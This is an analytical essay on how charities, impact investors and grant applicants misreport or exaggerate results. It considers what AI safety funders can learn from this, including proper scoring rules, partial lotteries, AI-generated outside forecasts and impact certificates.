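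Krishnan, Yetman and Yetman (2006) investigated these zeros in *Expense misreporting in nonprofit organizations*. Yetman told Byrne that they looked for charities whose websites showed signs of fundraising but whose tax forms showed no fundraising costs. They also obtained audited accounts for some charities, and these often listed fundraising expenses that the tax forms left out.

To test whether managers misreported on purpose, they used earlier evidence that donations and managers' pay depend partly on the share of spending that goes to programmes. Misreporting was more common where managers had more to gain from it. This is what we would expect if some managers hid costs to attract donors or raise their own pay, although charities with stronger incentives may also differ in other ways.

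*Misreporting Fundraising* (Keating, Parsons and Roberts, 2006) used a more direct check, the reports that some states require from professional fundraisers on their telephone campaigns. In New York, these firms kept 73 cents of every dollar they raised by telephone between 1994 and 2001. Any charity that hired one had fundraising costs, yet 16 per cent of the yearly tax forms from such charities showed none, and another 20 per cent appeared to show too little. In the published version, 74 per cent of filings failed to report telemarketing costs properly, a much higher figure, presumably because it counts more kinds of error.

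In their worked example, a charity already spends $90,000 a year, including $60,000 on programmes. A telephone campaign then raises $25,000, of which the fundraising firm keeps $18,750 and the charity spends the other $6,250 on programmes. Programmes make up 58 per cent of the charity's spending if it reports all the costs, but 69 per cent if it reports only the $6,250 it received.

Keating and colleagues mostly blame a lack of accounting skill, since smaller and less sophisticated charities were more likely to make this mistake. An inexperienced treasurer who receives a cheque for $6,250 might just enter $6,250. But incentives could still matter, because somebody will probably check the figures if a mistake makes the charity look wasteful, whereas a flattering mistake can go unnoticed for years. Pressure from donors can therefore inflate reports even if nobody intends to mislead them.

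The same pressure may also change how charities spend money. In their study of falling overheads, Lecy and Searing found that charities were spending less on staff wages but more on executive salaries and fundraising. Donors who ask charities to keep overheads down probably do not want this change.

However, Yetman also described a study, unpublished at the time, of charities that had lost assets to theft or misuse. Donors punished a charity less if it had been open about the loss.

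### Paying for impact but not for its size

Impact investors are supposed to care about results as well as returns. In *Do Investors Care about Impact?*, Heeb, Kölbel and colleagues (2022) tested whether they pay more for bigger results. They offered experienced Dutch investors a choice between two €1,000 funds that were identical except that one also reduced carbon dioxide emissions, by half a tonne for some investors and five tonnes for others. They varied the fees to find the largest extra fee each investor would pay for the sustainable fund, and carried out ten investors' choices with real money.

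They repeated the experiment with wealthy, dedicated impact investors, and with private investors who could compare both sustainable funds. To check the method, they also asked private investors to choose between two funds, one of which had returned either half a percentage point or five percentage points a year more than the other.

| Investors | Extra fee, smaller advantage | Extra fee, ten times the advantage |
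|---|---|---|
| Private, shown one sustainable fund | €42.49 | €48.78 |
| Dedicated impact investors, shown one sustainable fund | €48.38 | €49.64 |
| Private, shown both sustainable funds | €31.09 | €40.07 |
| Private, choosing by past returns | €12.82 | €121.22 |

The difference in the top row could easily be due to chance. With 196 investors, the experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect, but the fees were far from proportional to the impact. Afterwards, 95 per cent of the investors could state the exact carbon saving, so they weren't confused about it. They also paid nearly ten times as much for ten times the financial advantage.

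Comparing the two sustainable funds made investors somewhat more sensitive to impact. But when the researchers divided both funds' carbon savings by ten, investors paid almost the same fees as before, €28.01 and €36.89. Investors therefore paid about €31 for half a tonne when it was the worse of the two sustainable options and about €37 when it was the better one.

This gives sellers an incentive to offer investments that save little carbon. Suppose a seller can save carbon dioxide for €25 a tonne, roughly its price in the EU's emissions market at the time. Saving half a tonne costs €12.50, so charging €42.49 brings a profit of about €30, but saving five tonnes costs €125, so charging €48.78 brings a loss of about €76. If investors paid the same rate for five tonnes as for half a tonne, the seller could charge about €425 and would profit from providing them.

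The same problem discourages sellers from measuring their impact. Proving that a fund saves five tonnes instead of half a tonne would earn the seller about €6 more, but the measurement might show that the fund saves nothing. A seller who can already plausibly claim some impact is therefore better off not measuring it.

Larger samples show a little more sensitivity. Dertwinkel-Kalt, Eller and colleagues (2026), in *Financing Climate Protection*, ran a similar experiment with 1,219 German investors, who paid about 20 per cent more for ten times the impact. Investors responded more to the difference in impact when they saw it on a strict label than when they read about it in plain text. The strict label gave one green leaf out of five to the fund that saved half a tonne and three to the fund that saved five tonnes. A looser label gave the same funds three and five leaves, and investors responded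 less.

People may also respond better to benefits measured in units they can compare with the price. Heeb and colleagues mention another experiment in which the benefit was money for charity, and people did pay in proportion to it. A euro for charity is easy to compare with a euro in fees, but few people know what a tonne of carbon dioxide is worth.

### Pledges and shareholdings

Signing the responsible-investment pledge seems to attract money in the United States, even if the signatory doesn't change what it buys. Kim and Yoon (2021), in *Analyzing Active Managers’ Commitment to ESG*, found that American mutual funds attracted much more money after signing, but their average ESG scores did not improve. ThinkAdvisor's *How Committed to ESG Are Asset Managers Really* (2020), which covers an earlier draft, puts the inflow at 4.3 per cent a quarter over the six quarters after signing. The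 later version, *Analyzing Active Fund Managers’ Commitment to ESG* (2022), also examined the funds' share trades and votes and found no evidence of meaningful change.

Gibson Brandon and colleagues compared institutions around the world. Outside the United States, signatories' portfolios had ESG scores about 13 per cent of a standard deviation higher than those of non-signatories, and their scores rose after they signed. American signatories scored no higher than other American investors, and those that reported no use of ESG information scored about 26 per cent of a standard deviation lower. American institutions also took in more money from clients after signing, while the researchers found no similar gain elsewhere. The pledge was therefore less informative in the United States, where it was more profitable, as we would expect if some institutions signed mainly to attract clients.

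Scores outside the United States are only slightly better, and they aren't evidence of impact because they rate the companies in a portfolio rather than the investor's effect on them. A fund can improve its score by replacing an oil company's shares with a software company's, without necessarily changing what either company does.

### Do the remedies change behaviour?

Counterfactual tests address this problem by checking what the investor added. Heeb and Kölbel (2021) suggest that investors can add most by funding small, young companies that struggle to get money elsewhere, or by pressing companies to change where they have room to improve. A fund that could show several banks had refused a company a loan would have a better claim to have contributed to that company's later success than a fund that bought shares in a large, profitable company. The Green Climate Fund also recommends evaluations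 that compare results with what would have happened without the investment.

However, investors disagree about what such a test should measure. Cremasco (2020) interviewed most of Italy's impact-investing practitioners and found six views of additionality. In Sustainable Investor's *Impact Washing to Face Real World Check*, an adviser at the European fund industry's trade association argues for separating a company's impact from its investors' impact, but warns against putting investor impact into law before academics agree on it. The industry has an interest in avoiding new rules, but he is right that investor impact is hard to measure.

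Explaining the difference to buyers has some effect. In *Beliefs About the Climate Impact of Green Investing*, Heeb, Kölbel and Weder (2025) asked 182 academic experts and 2,101 German private investors about a typical green fund. The median investor thought that putting €10,000 into it for ten years would offset 10 per cent of an average person's carbon footprint. The experts' median was 2 per cent, and their most common answer was zero. Investors who learned what the experts thought were willing to pay an average fee of 0.47 per cent for the fund, compared with 0.61 per cent for those who didn't. Better information therefore reduced the reward for an exaggerated claim by about a quarter, but most of the informed investors still preferred the green fund to an ordinary one.

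There is also some evidence that outside checks improve charities' accounts. Krishnan and colleagues found less misreporting among charities that used an outside accountant, and Yetman and Yetman (2004), in *The Effects of Governance on the Financial Reporting Quality of Nonprofit Organizations*, found better reporting where governance was stronger. Honest charities may be more willing to hire accountants, so these comparisons probably overstate the effect. Clearer rules also seem to help, since misreporting became less likely after SOP 98-2, an accounting standard on when charities can count part of a fundraising campaign as programme spending.

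The Operating Principles for Impact Management, launched in 2019 by the World Bank Group's International Finance Corporation, require signatories to establish what they contribute to each investment's impact, disclose each year how they follow the nine principles, and arrange regular independent verification. But the verifier mainly checks the investor's procedures, not whether its investments did any good. Nobody seems to have compared signatories' investments before and after they joined. Since so many American funds signed the earlier pledge without changing their holdings, signing these principles is weak evidence of a change in behaviour.

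Regulators have more power than the organisers of a voluntary pledge because they can punish misleading claims. Since May 2024, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority has required the firms it authorises to make sustainability claims that are fair, clear and not misleading. A fund that wants the regulator's "Sustainability Impact" label must also have a theory of change, much like the theory of impact in a grant application, and a way of measuring its results. This should make claims easier to check, but it could also do little more than lead funds to write more polished theories.

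The EU's disclosure rules have applied since 2021 and sort funds into categories by their stated aims. Many sellers came to treat these categories as quality labels, although they were never intended as such. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed new categories with minimum standards, which had not come into force in 2026. Some evidence suggests that managers of funds in the intermediate category chose companies with better ESG scores after the EU announced the original rules, but that managers in the most ambitious category did not, possibly because they already held such companies.

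The best evidence that a legal change affected shareholdings comes from Britain, where the Law Commission clarified in 2013 that investment managers could consider ESG issues without breaching their duties to clients. Gibson Brandon and colleagues found that British signatories of the responsible-investment pledge then improved their ESG scores relative to British non-signatories. This is only one case, but it suggests that some signatories had been willing to keep their pledge but worried about the law. Clarifying the law was more useful than punishing them for greenwashing would have been.

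### What carries over to AI safety

AI safety funders, like charity donors, don't use the services they pay for, so they don't notice directly if a service is poor. A philanthropist who funds a training programme doesn't take the course, just as a food bank's donor doesn't eat the food. Most of the hoped-for benefit is also years away, and most of the available information comes from people who want another grant. Errors that make grantees look good can therefore go uncorrected as easily in AI safety as they do in charities' tax forms.

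AI safety funders know far more about their field than an ordinary donor knows about food banks. That should make them harder to impress, but expertise doesn't protect them completely. In the Dutch experiment, the dedicated impact investors were no more sensitive to impact than the others. They saw only one sustainable fund, though, while grantmakers compare many proposals and are supposed to consider how much each will achieve. A funder could test its own staff by giving some evaluators a training proposal with evidence for three additional researchers, and others the same proposal with equally good evidence for 30. If the ratings were similar, applicants would have little reason to estimate the number carefully.

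AI safety claims are harder to compare than climate claims because they have no agreed outcome measure. Nobody can convert a trained researcher and a policy report into the same unit, so applicants can choose whichever measure makes their work look best. But investors largely ignored the size of the carbon saving even though they understood the unit and remembered the number, so an agreed measure would help only if it changed funders' decisions.

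Side-by-side comparison seems worth copying, as long as the funder uses the same reference points in every round. Otherwise a mediocre training programme will look impressive in a weak round, just as half a tonne looked impressive next to a twentieth of a tonne. A funder could ask evaluators in every round to rate new proposals against the same few past grants with known results.

Independent checks would be practical for large grants but not for most small ones. A check costing $10,000 would use less than 1 per cent of an average Coefficient Giving grant in 2025, but more than a quarter of an average grant from the Long-Term Future Fund in 2022 and early 2023. Funders could instead check a random sample of small grants, which would give every recipient some reason to be accurate. They would also need to avoid shutting out people who can't afford to collect evidence. The Smith School of Enterprise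 and the Environment's *Impact investing could entrench inequality without better monitoring* (2024) warns that current ways of measuring impact investments may worsen unequal access to capital while leaving room for impact washing.

Common definitions would cost much less. Training programmes could agree on what counts as a job in AI safety, how long after the course to survey alumni, and how to treat those who don't answer. SOP 98-2 is an encouraging precedent. Funders should still avoid relying on a single figure, such as an employment rate, which programmes can raise by admitting only applicants who are already likely to find jobs.

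Additionality may be easier to test in AI safety than in the stock market, because AI safety has only a few large funders and they can talk to each other. A grantmaker can ask whether another funder was about to pay for the same project, while someone who buys shares on an exchange usually doesn't know who else would have bought them. If another funder was about to pay, the grant may still have some impact by freeing that funder's money for something else.

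Funders can also make it safer for grantees to report bad news. Yetman's study suggests that donors treat charities better when the charities are open about a theft, but an AI safety grantee has little way of knowing whether a funder would respond the same way to an admitted failure. A funder could reassure grantees by publishing a case in which a grantee admitted that a project had failed and still got its next grant.

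## Rewarding accurate forecasts of impact

Besides forgiving grantees who admit a failure, a funder could give them credit for having predicted it. Applicants would attach probabilities to outcomes that somebody can check by a certain date, and their accuracy would affect their later funding. Someone who gave her project a 20 per cent chance and then failed would lose little, while someone who kept claiming 90 per cent and failed half the time would find it harder to get another grant. The procedure would go roughly like this:

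1. The applicant and the funder agree on a few questions, with a date for each and the evidence that would settle it.
2. The applicant states a probability for each outcome, assuming that she gets the money.
3. After the date, someone with no stake in the project checks what happened.
4. The funder scores her probabilities and considers the score when she next applies.

The same method could work for each of the indirect rationales.

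| Claim | Question | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A training grant produces researchers | Will at least six of the ten trainees have paid jobs in AI safety on 1 December 2028? | An outsider looks up all ten |
| A policy project changes testing | Will a government institute name our test in a published evaluation by 30 June 2029? | The evaluation |
| An employee makes a company more careful | By 1 December 2029, will I have persuaded the company to test models for this danger before staff use them? | A dated proposal and an account from the person who decided |

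The training question doesn't cover counterfactual impact. To cover it, the applicant would also have to forecast how many similar people would get such jobs without the programme.

### How the Brier score rewards honesty

The best-known way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the predicted event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

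Suppose the applicant with the policy project believes that the institute has a 0.1 chance of naming her test. If she reports 0.1, she loses 0.81 if it happens and 0.01 if it doesn't, so her expected loss is 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09. If she reports 0.5, she loses 0.25 either way. In general, misreporting increases her expected loss by the square of the gap between what she reports and what she believes. The Brier score is therefore a proper scoring rule, which means that reporting your true belief gives you the best expected score.

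The Brier score penalises overstated long shots only lightly, though. Overstating a 1 per cent chance as 5 per cent adds only 0.0016 to the expected loss, a hundredth of the penalty for overstating 10 per cent as 50 per cent. Yet a funder that believed either claim would overvalue the project fivefold. *Elicitation for Aggregation* (2014) describes another popular proper rule, which scores the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Under that rule, the penalty for the first overstatement is about a fifteenth of the penalty for the second, so the rule suits speculative projects better.

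All proper scoring rules reward honesty, but they differ in how much they reward finding things out. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives the example of an expert who can make test flips of a coin before forecasting how it will land, and who will make more of them under some rules than others. A funder would likewise want a rule that makes it worth the applicant's time to call the institute before forecasting.

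*Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) points out that the usual theory also assumes people don't mind risk. Under the Brier score, reporting 0.5 guarantees the same loss whatever happens, so risk-averse people have a reason to shift their reports towards 0.5. An applicant who believes the probability is 0.1 might therefore report 0.2, which would look like inflation to the funder.

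Applicants can forecast numerical outcomes as percentiles. One suggestion is that grant forms ask for the 5th, 50th, 99th and 99.9th percentile outcomes, so that applicants can describe their dreams and also commit to a result that a funder can judge them by. The standard scoring rule for percentiles discourages exaggeration well in the middle of the range, but barely at the top. If an applicant adds 100 researchers to her median estimate and the outcome is below her honest figure, her penalty rises by 50. If she adds 100 to her 99.9th percentile, it rises by only 0.1. Counting how often outcomes exceed her 99.9th percentile wouldn't reveal the exaggeration either, since even an honest figure should be exceeded only about once in 1,000 projects. This is a serious limit for funders who expect most of their impact to come from rare great successes, because those are the successes applicants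 can exaggerate most safely.

### When the forecast decides the grant

So far, the applicant has cared only about her score. Now suppose the funder requires a stated chance of at least 0.3. An applicant who believes the chance is 0.1 will be rejected if she is honest, but if she reports 0.3, she wins a grant worth V to her. The lie adds only 0.04 to her expected Brier loss.

The funder could require her to bet money on her claim, winning 0.7k if the project succeeds and losing 0.3k if it fails, where k is the size of the bet. The bet is fair for someone whose true chance of success is 0.3. This applicant's true chance is 0.1, so her expected value is 0.1 × 0.7k − 0.9 × 0.3k = −0.2k. She will still exaggerate unless 0.2k is more than V, which requires k to exceed 5V. She would then lose more than 1.5V if the project failed.

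If the grant is worth $30,000 to her, she would have to risk over $45,000, which most applicants can't pay. The funder would also owe over $105,000 whenever a project succeeded. An honest applicant whose true chance is 0.3 would break even on the bet on average, but would have a 70 per cent chance of losing more than the grant is worth to her. The bet has to be larger still to deter people just below the bar. For someone whose true chance is 0.25, k has to be more than 20V.

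*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) proposes another remedy, which is to compensate forecasters so that they have no stake in the decision. In its example, a mayor plans to hold a ceremony in the park but will hire a banquet hall if a weather forecaster says rain is likely enough. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gets a small kickback if the mayor hires it, so he has a reason to predict rain. If the mayor pays him the same amount when the ceremony is in the park, he no longer cares where it takes place, and an ordinary proper scoring rule gives him a reason to report what he believes.

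In grantmaking, this would mean paying rejected applicants as much as the grant would have been worth to them. The Long-Term Future Fund rejected about four applications for each one it accepted in the year to March 2024, so it would have made about four such payments for every grant, and the payments would have attracted many more applicants. It would also have had to know how much the grant was worth to each rejected applicant. Boutilier shows that if the decision maker is somewhat wrong about this, exaggeration is limited but doesn't disappear.

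A third remedy is to expect exaggeration and allow for it. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, study an agent whose report earns an accuracy score and also determines whether the agent is approved. They write about AI agents and marketplaces, but a grant applicant is in the same position. They show that when it is possible to approve everyone above a certain true probability and nobody below it, the best approval rule always gives some people a reason to misreport. The funder can still choose the right projects by setting the bar for reported probability higher than the true probability it wants.

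Suppose a grant is worth V to the applicant, the penalty for each point of Brier loss is 4V, and the funder wants every project with a true chance of success above 0.3. The funder should then set the bar at 0.8. An applicant who believes the chance is 0.3 but claims 0.8 loses an expected (0.8 − 0.3)² × 4V = V, which cancels out the grant. Applicants who believe their chance is between 0.3 and 0.8 therefore gain by claiming 0.8, while those below 0.3 do better to be honest and accept rejection. The funder picks the right projects even though many of the winners have inflated their chances, so inflated claims don't always mean that a funder is choosing badly.

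This improves the sorting, but applicants still couldn't afford the penalties. An applicant who claims 0.8 and fails would lose about 2.6V, even more than in the bet. The penalty must also be at least about 2V per point of Brier loss, because a smaller one wouldn't deter anyone even from claiming certainty.

### Reputation

Instead of charging applicants for inaccurate forecasts, a funder could reject their later applications. If an applicant has a 14 per cent chance of winning each later grant, as in the earlier invented example, excluding her from 11 of them would reduce her expected winnings by about 1.5V. But the funder would have to wait for a pattern of inaccurate forecasts rather than act on one failure, because an applicant who honestly forecasts a 0.3 chance of success fails 70 per cent of the time.

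Suppose an applicant always says 0.3 when the true chance is 0.1. After 20 independent forecasts, the funder could reject anyone who had two or fewer come true. The funder would then reject this applicant about two-thirds of the time, and would wrongly reject an honest applicant, whose 0.3 forecasts were accurate, less than 4 per cent of the time. Grant writeups at Open Philanthropy contained between three and eight predictions each, according to Prieto. At that rate, an applicant would reach 20 forecasts after three to seven grants. In practice the funder would need forecasts from more grants, because forecasts about the same project tend to succeed or fail together.

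### Outside forecasters

The funder could instead get its probabilities from somebody who doesn't want the grant. Applicants could still influence what that person reads, but they would gain nothing by inflating their own estimates.

Founders Pledge reports that crowds of forecasters can outperform subject experts, though so far only on narrow, well-defined, short-term questions. Individual forecasters may disagree too much for a funder to rely on one of them. GiveWell asked for forecasts of American spending on global health in 2026 as a percentage of its 2024 level, and the answers from nine outside experts ranged from 20 to 85 per cent. The experts' overall figure was 52 per cent, as was that of a group of superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records), while GiveWell's staff said 36 per cent. Better forecasts may not change what a funder does. When GiveWell paid for outside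 forecasts, it estimated only a 20 per cent chance that they would change even one grant decision by March 2026.

AI could make outside forecasts cheap enough for small grants. FutureSearch's *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants* reports that its test cost $57 and covered 18 AI safety proposals at three funding levels each. The tool averaged 78 searches per proposal. Timaeus had merged into Resolution since posting its proposal. Full funding raised its forecast only from 46 to 49 per cent, partly because the researchers already had large institutional backing, which an applicant might not have volunteered.

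FutureSearch also gave three of the proposals to Claude Code, an AI agent made by Anthropic, and compared the chances of success without the donor's money.

| Proposal | FutureSearch | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| ControlAI gets 250 parliamentarians to sign its statements | 39% | 55% |
| Two AI companies or government institutes report using Transluce's tools | 21% | 25% |
| An outside body uses or cites GPAI Policy Lab's work | 11% | 28% |

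Claude accepted ControlAI's count of its supporters, while FutureSearch's tool counted only sitting members who were listed individually. Claude also called an evaluation of ControlAI's campaign independent, despite a disclaimer at the top that its authors overlapped with the group's staff. An AI forecaster can evidently be misled by a flattering claim. But on the third proposal, Claude found good news that FutureSearch's tool had missed, including that the lab's chief executive sits on a panel advising on Europe's AI law.

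The two tools differed by 16 or 17 percentage points on two of the three proposals. For 11 of the 18 proposals, FutureSearch estimated that full funding would raise the chance of success by less than 17 points, so switching tools could change the forecast by more than the grant would. FutureSearch reports that its forecaster has outperformed leading AI agents on thousands of other questions, but it sells the forecaster, and these forecasts are still untested.

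If an outside forecaster gives a good project a very low chance of success and the funder rejects it, nobody finds out that the forecast was wrong. According to Lovén and Tarkoma, earlier work on decision markets found that using forecasts to choose between options undermines honest reporting unless every option has some chance of being chosen. A funder can meet this condition by choosing projects partly at random.

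### Lotteries as a limit on persuasion

In a partial lottery, the funder rejects the weakest proposals and picks winners at random from the rest, so even the most persuasive applicant can only get a place in the draw.

The earlier invented example, in which a funder can pay for a tenth of its direct and indirect proposals, shows the downside of this. Suppose the funder enters the top 30 per cent in a draw, so that each has a one in three chance of being funded. The table shows an indirect applicant with an exactly average project, who can exaggerate her claim by 1.

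| How the funder chooses | Her chance if honest | Her chance if she exaggerates | Average true value of grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face value, top tenth | 14% | 29% | 0.86 |
| Face value, lottery | 12% | 18% | 0.74 |
| Discounted estimates, top tenth | 1.7% | 5.2% | 1.28 |
| Discounted estimates, lottery | 7.1% | 12.8% | 0.79 |

The lottery works fairly well for a funder that takes estimates at face value. It cuts the gain from exaggerating by more than half and lowers the average value of the funder's grants by about a seventh. The lottery is a bad idea for a funder that already discounts estimates properly, because it lowers that value by more than a third. It also gives the average applicant more to gain by exaggerating than before, since the bar is now low enough for her to reach.

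Either funder would lose little by holding a small lottery among the proposals closest to the cutoff, since it can barely tell those proposals apart. The applicants who lost would also be a fair comparison group. If chance alone decided which of two similar groups got upskilling grants, any large difference in their later careers would probably be due to the money. The comparison would also test forecasts of what applicants would have done without a grant. A funder can't check those forecasts if it rejects only the people it expects to do worse.

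### How well grantmakers forecast their own grants

Most of the evidence on forecasting grants comes from Open Philanthropy. According to its *Internal Forecasts*, staff began recording explicit probabilities in early 2016 to state the predictions implicit in their decisions. By March 2022 they had made 2,850 predictions. Of the 1,345 that had come due, staff had scored 743 as true or false, marked 115 as not assessed, and left 487 unscored, many of them until the grant came up for renewal. The scored predictions may therefore not be typical.

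The forecasts by Open Philanthropy's staff were reasonably well calibrated, but calibration alone doesn't help a funder choose between grants. If half of all grants succeed, a grantmaker can be perfectly calibrated by giving every grant a 50 per cent chance, without learning which ones to make. The ability to tell likely successes from likely failures is called resolution, and it counts towards the Brier score along with calibration. The staff's average Brier score was 0.217, while always answering 50 per cent would have scored 0.25. Prieto attributes the difference mostly to good calibration and describes the forecasts' resolution as low, at 0.037 on a scale from 0 to 0.25.

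For comparison, untrained first-year participants in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, scored 0.21. This suggests that grantmakers found it hard to predict what would happen to a grant even after investigating it, though it doesn't show that the tournament participants were better forecasters, because they answered different questions. The grantmakers made most of their forecasts in seconds or minutes. More effort might improve the forecasts, but Prieto wasn't sure it would be worth the time.

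Surprisingly, long-range forecasts were about as accurate as short-range ones. Prieto suggests this may be because staff made long-range forecasts only about things that seemed easy to predict. Applicants who chose their own questions could do the same.

Grantmakers, like applicants, have a reason to inflate forecasts that help to decide a grant. A grantmaker who wants a colleague to approve her recommendation has a reason to write 95 per cent instead of 80. That might explain why the staff's most confident predictions did so badly, but there were only eight of those, so it could also be chance.

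Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) still has its grantmakers forecast the results of grants, but it seems to have published no figures on their accuracy since 2022. It closed its fund for forecasting projects in March 2026, though it still supports some such projects through other funds.

Other funders' results also suggest that outcomes are hard to predict, and that funders can be too pessimistic. GiveWell staff publish forecasts with their grants (GiveWell, 2024) and now review some grants two or three years later. In one review, GiveWell found that a programme had been about twice as cost-effective as expected, because it reached roughly twice as many children at about half the cost per child. Reviews can also contain errors, and GiveWell had to correct an estimate of impact in *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks* (2025) 12 days after publication. In a trial described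 in Astral Codex Ten's *Impact market mini grants results*, investors backed 18 small projects. Some collapsed, while others ended up worth far more than the investors had predicted.

### What AI safety funders ask for

No AI safety funder seems to ask for probabilities on its application form, but some ask for milestones. Foresight Institute requires grantees to report twice a year on their progress against agreed milestones (*Guidelines and Policies*, 2025), and says that later payments on larger projects may depend on progress (*Secure AI Grant*). Britain's AI Security Institute pays some grants monthly in arrears, subject to milestone-based reports.

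A milestone is hard to interpret without a probability, which would take an applicant a few minutes to add. If she promises a working tool by June, she may be certain of it or only hopeful, and missing the date would mean something different in each case. If payment depends on the milestone, she also has a reason to promise too little rather than too much.

The platform behind the $1 million grant round in the summer of 2026 would be a good place to try this. *We're building grantmaking.ai* describes how reviewers could build a public track record by consistently writing thoughtful reviews, and perhaps later direct money themselves. Without forecasts, this system could reward reviewers for writing persuasively, as grants can reward applicants. If reviewers had made three forecasts about each of the round's 33 grants, the platform could eventually have judged them on 99 results.

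### What forecasts would miss or distort

Forecasting questions with checkable answers tend to leave out things that matter. FutureSearch asked whether a named outside actor would take a costly, publicly documented action based on a project's work. That question didn't suit Mox, a community resource, or Doom Debates, which tries to raise awareness, so FutureSearch excluded both. Even for suitable projects, the answer can depend on the question's wording. The AI Futures Project's two most-cited works came out before August 2026, so FutureSearch wouldn't count a government document that cited them.

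A forecasting question can also miss unexpected results. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* describes a grant that supported a proposal to change how Seattle votes. The proposal failed, but a rival proposal that its opponents had put forward as a distraction unexpectedly passed, so Seattle still got a new voting method. This outcome would count as a failure on a question about the original proposal.

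Scoring forecasts gives applicants less reason to pursue citations than paying for citations would, because a researcher who gives herself a 15 per cent chance of a citation and doesn't get one has forecast well. She can spend her time on something better without hurting her score. A funder can also ask applicants to forecast an expert's judgement instead of a milestone. One Open Philanthropy prediction gave a 75 per cent chance that a trusted expert would think a grantee's work "very good" after two years. Such a question can cover nearly anything a reviewer values, provided the expert doesn't know what the applicant predicted.

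When a funder decides on the next grant, nobody can yet score a forecast about whether a project will help prevent a catastrophe in the 2030s. Past long-range forecasts offer little guidance either. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for the track record of forecasts made at least ten years ahead and found it hard to learn much from them, partly because many were too vague to judge. The best response is for the funder to score applicants only on the early steps in their theory of impact and estimate the later steps itself, as it would with a published list of intermediate goals. The later steps would still be untested.

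Applicants also influence the outcomes they forecast. This is usually good, since someone who has predicted that a tool will be ready by June has one more reason to finish it. But an applicant who gave her project a 0.1 chance of success would lose 0.81 on the Brier score if it succeeded and 0.01 if it failed. If her next grant depended mostly on accuracy, she would be better off letting the project fail. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) addresses a related problem, in which a forecast guides someone else's action. It proposes rewarding the forecaster mainly for how well things turn out, and adding a reward for accuracy that is too small to make a worse action attractive. A funder could similarly base its next decision mostly on what the grantee achieved and only slightly on how well she predicted it.

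The last difficulty is that people look like better forecasters when their projects' outcomes are easy to predict. With honest forecasts, a project with a 95 or 5 per cent chance of success has an expected Brier loss of 0.0475, while one with an even chance has an expected loss of 0.25. Applicants whose projects have close to even odds therefore look worst, and anybody can improve their average by adding an easy question, such as whether they will publish a report.

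A funder can correct for this by comparing each applicant with an outside forecaster who answers the same questions. If both say 95 per cent for the report, she gains nothing by including it. If the outsider says 50 per cent for a difficult experiment and she correctly says 70, her expected loss is 0.21 against the outsider's 0.25, so she gets credit for knowing something the outsider didn't, which is what a funder most needs from an applicant. FutureSearch's forecasts cost about a dollar each, so funders could afford the comparison even for the smallest grants, if the AI forecasts prove accurate enough to serve as the standard.

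## Paying for results after the fact

In retroactive funding, a funder waits to see what a project achieves before paying for it, so it doesn't need a forecast. The payment can be as simple as a gift for good work. In June 2022 the Long-Term Future Fund gave an organiser of MATS, the mentoring programme, $27,000 for managing its first two rounds. A prize is a retroactive payment announced in advance, so unlike an unexpected payment, it can motivate the work it rewards.

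Most people need money before the results are in, though. An investor can fund the work upfront by buying an impact certificate, a tradable claim to the credit for a project. If the work goes well, the investor can later sell the certificate to a funder. If it goes badly, the investor bears the loss instead of the funder.

### One project from start to finish

In 2023 Astral Codex Ten and the betting site Manifold Markets tried paying for results after the fact with 18 small projects. They promised to spend at least $20,000 on certificates of forecasting projects that turned out well. One of the 18 was Manifolio, William Howard's tool for working out how much to bet on Manifold.

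1. Howard kept 25 per cent of the certificate and sold the other 75 per cent to six investors for $4,000, which valued the whole project at about $5,300.
2. He built the tool.
3. About six months later, five judges estimated what each project was worth, and the organisers offered to pay the median estimate.
4. The organisers then raised their offer for Manifolio to $9,200, of which the investors were due $6,900 and Howard $2,300.

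The investors made a profit of 73 per cent, but only because the organisers later added about $10,000 for two projects they especially liked, including Manifolio. At the judges' median, 17 of the 18 projects would have lost money for their investors. Austin Chen was an investor in Manifolio as well as a judge and one of the final funders. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, decided not to worry about this in a test run, partly because Chen was still giving away more than he received.

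The case for involving investors depends on them picking projects better than the funder does. Astral Codex Ten's *Impact Markets* gives the example of malaria projects that cost $1 million each, of which a quarter succeed. A funder that can't tell which will succeed spends an average of $4 million per success. An investor whose picks succeed half the time spends $2 million, so both are better off if the funder buys each success from the investor for between $2 million and $4 million.

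Investors also expect a return for waiting. If a $50,000 project has a 20 per cent chance of success, the funder would have to pay $250,000 for a success to let investors break even on average, and about $380,000 if they wanted a return of 15 per cent a year over three years.

### What the trials found

| Trial | Invested at the start | Projects | Paid afterwards | Organisers' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
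| Forecasting projects, 2023 | $33,220 | 18 | About $31,000 | 4 out of 10 |
| Projects for Manifold users, 2023–24 | Little | 12 | $16,000 | A simple prize would have done as well |
| Projects without an ordinary grant, 2024 | About $50,000 | 12 | Not published | "Okay", but too few investors |
| Essays on China's future, 2024 | Nothing | Not given | $6,000 offered in prizes | Missed its goals |

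Alexander gave the score of 4, though a Manifund organiser, writing on Astral Codex Ten, thought 6 was fairer. Alexander's main complaint was that he and Chen disagreed with the investors' choices. The best-funded project spent $8,000 on subsidising real-money prediction markets, and the judges couldn't see what this added to the markets that already existed. Nobody invested in the Base Rate Times, a news site built around forecasts, because its founder valued it at $20,000. He made it with his own money, and the judges thought it was worth $6,000, more than their median valuation of all but one of the funded projects. The investors had never seen this funder buy anything, so they may have had little chance of predicting what it would value. But nothing in the trial suggests that they were better than the funder at picking projects.

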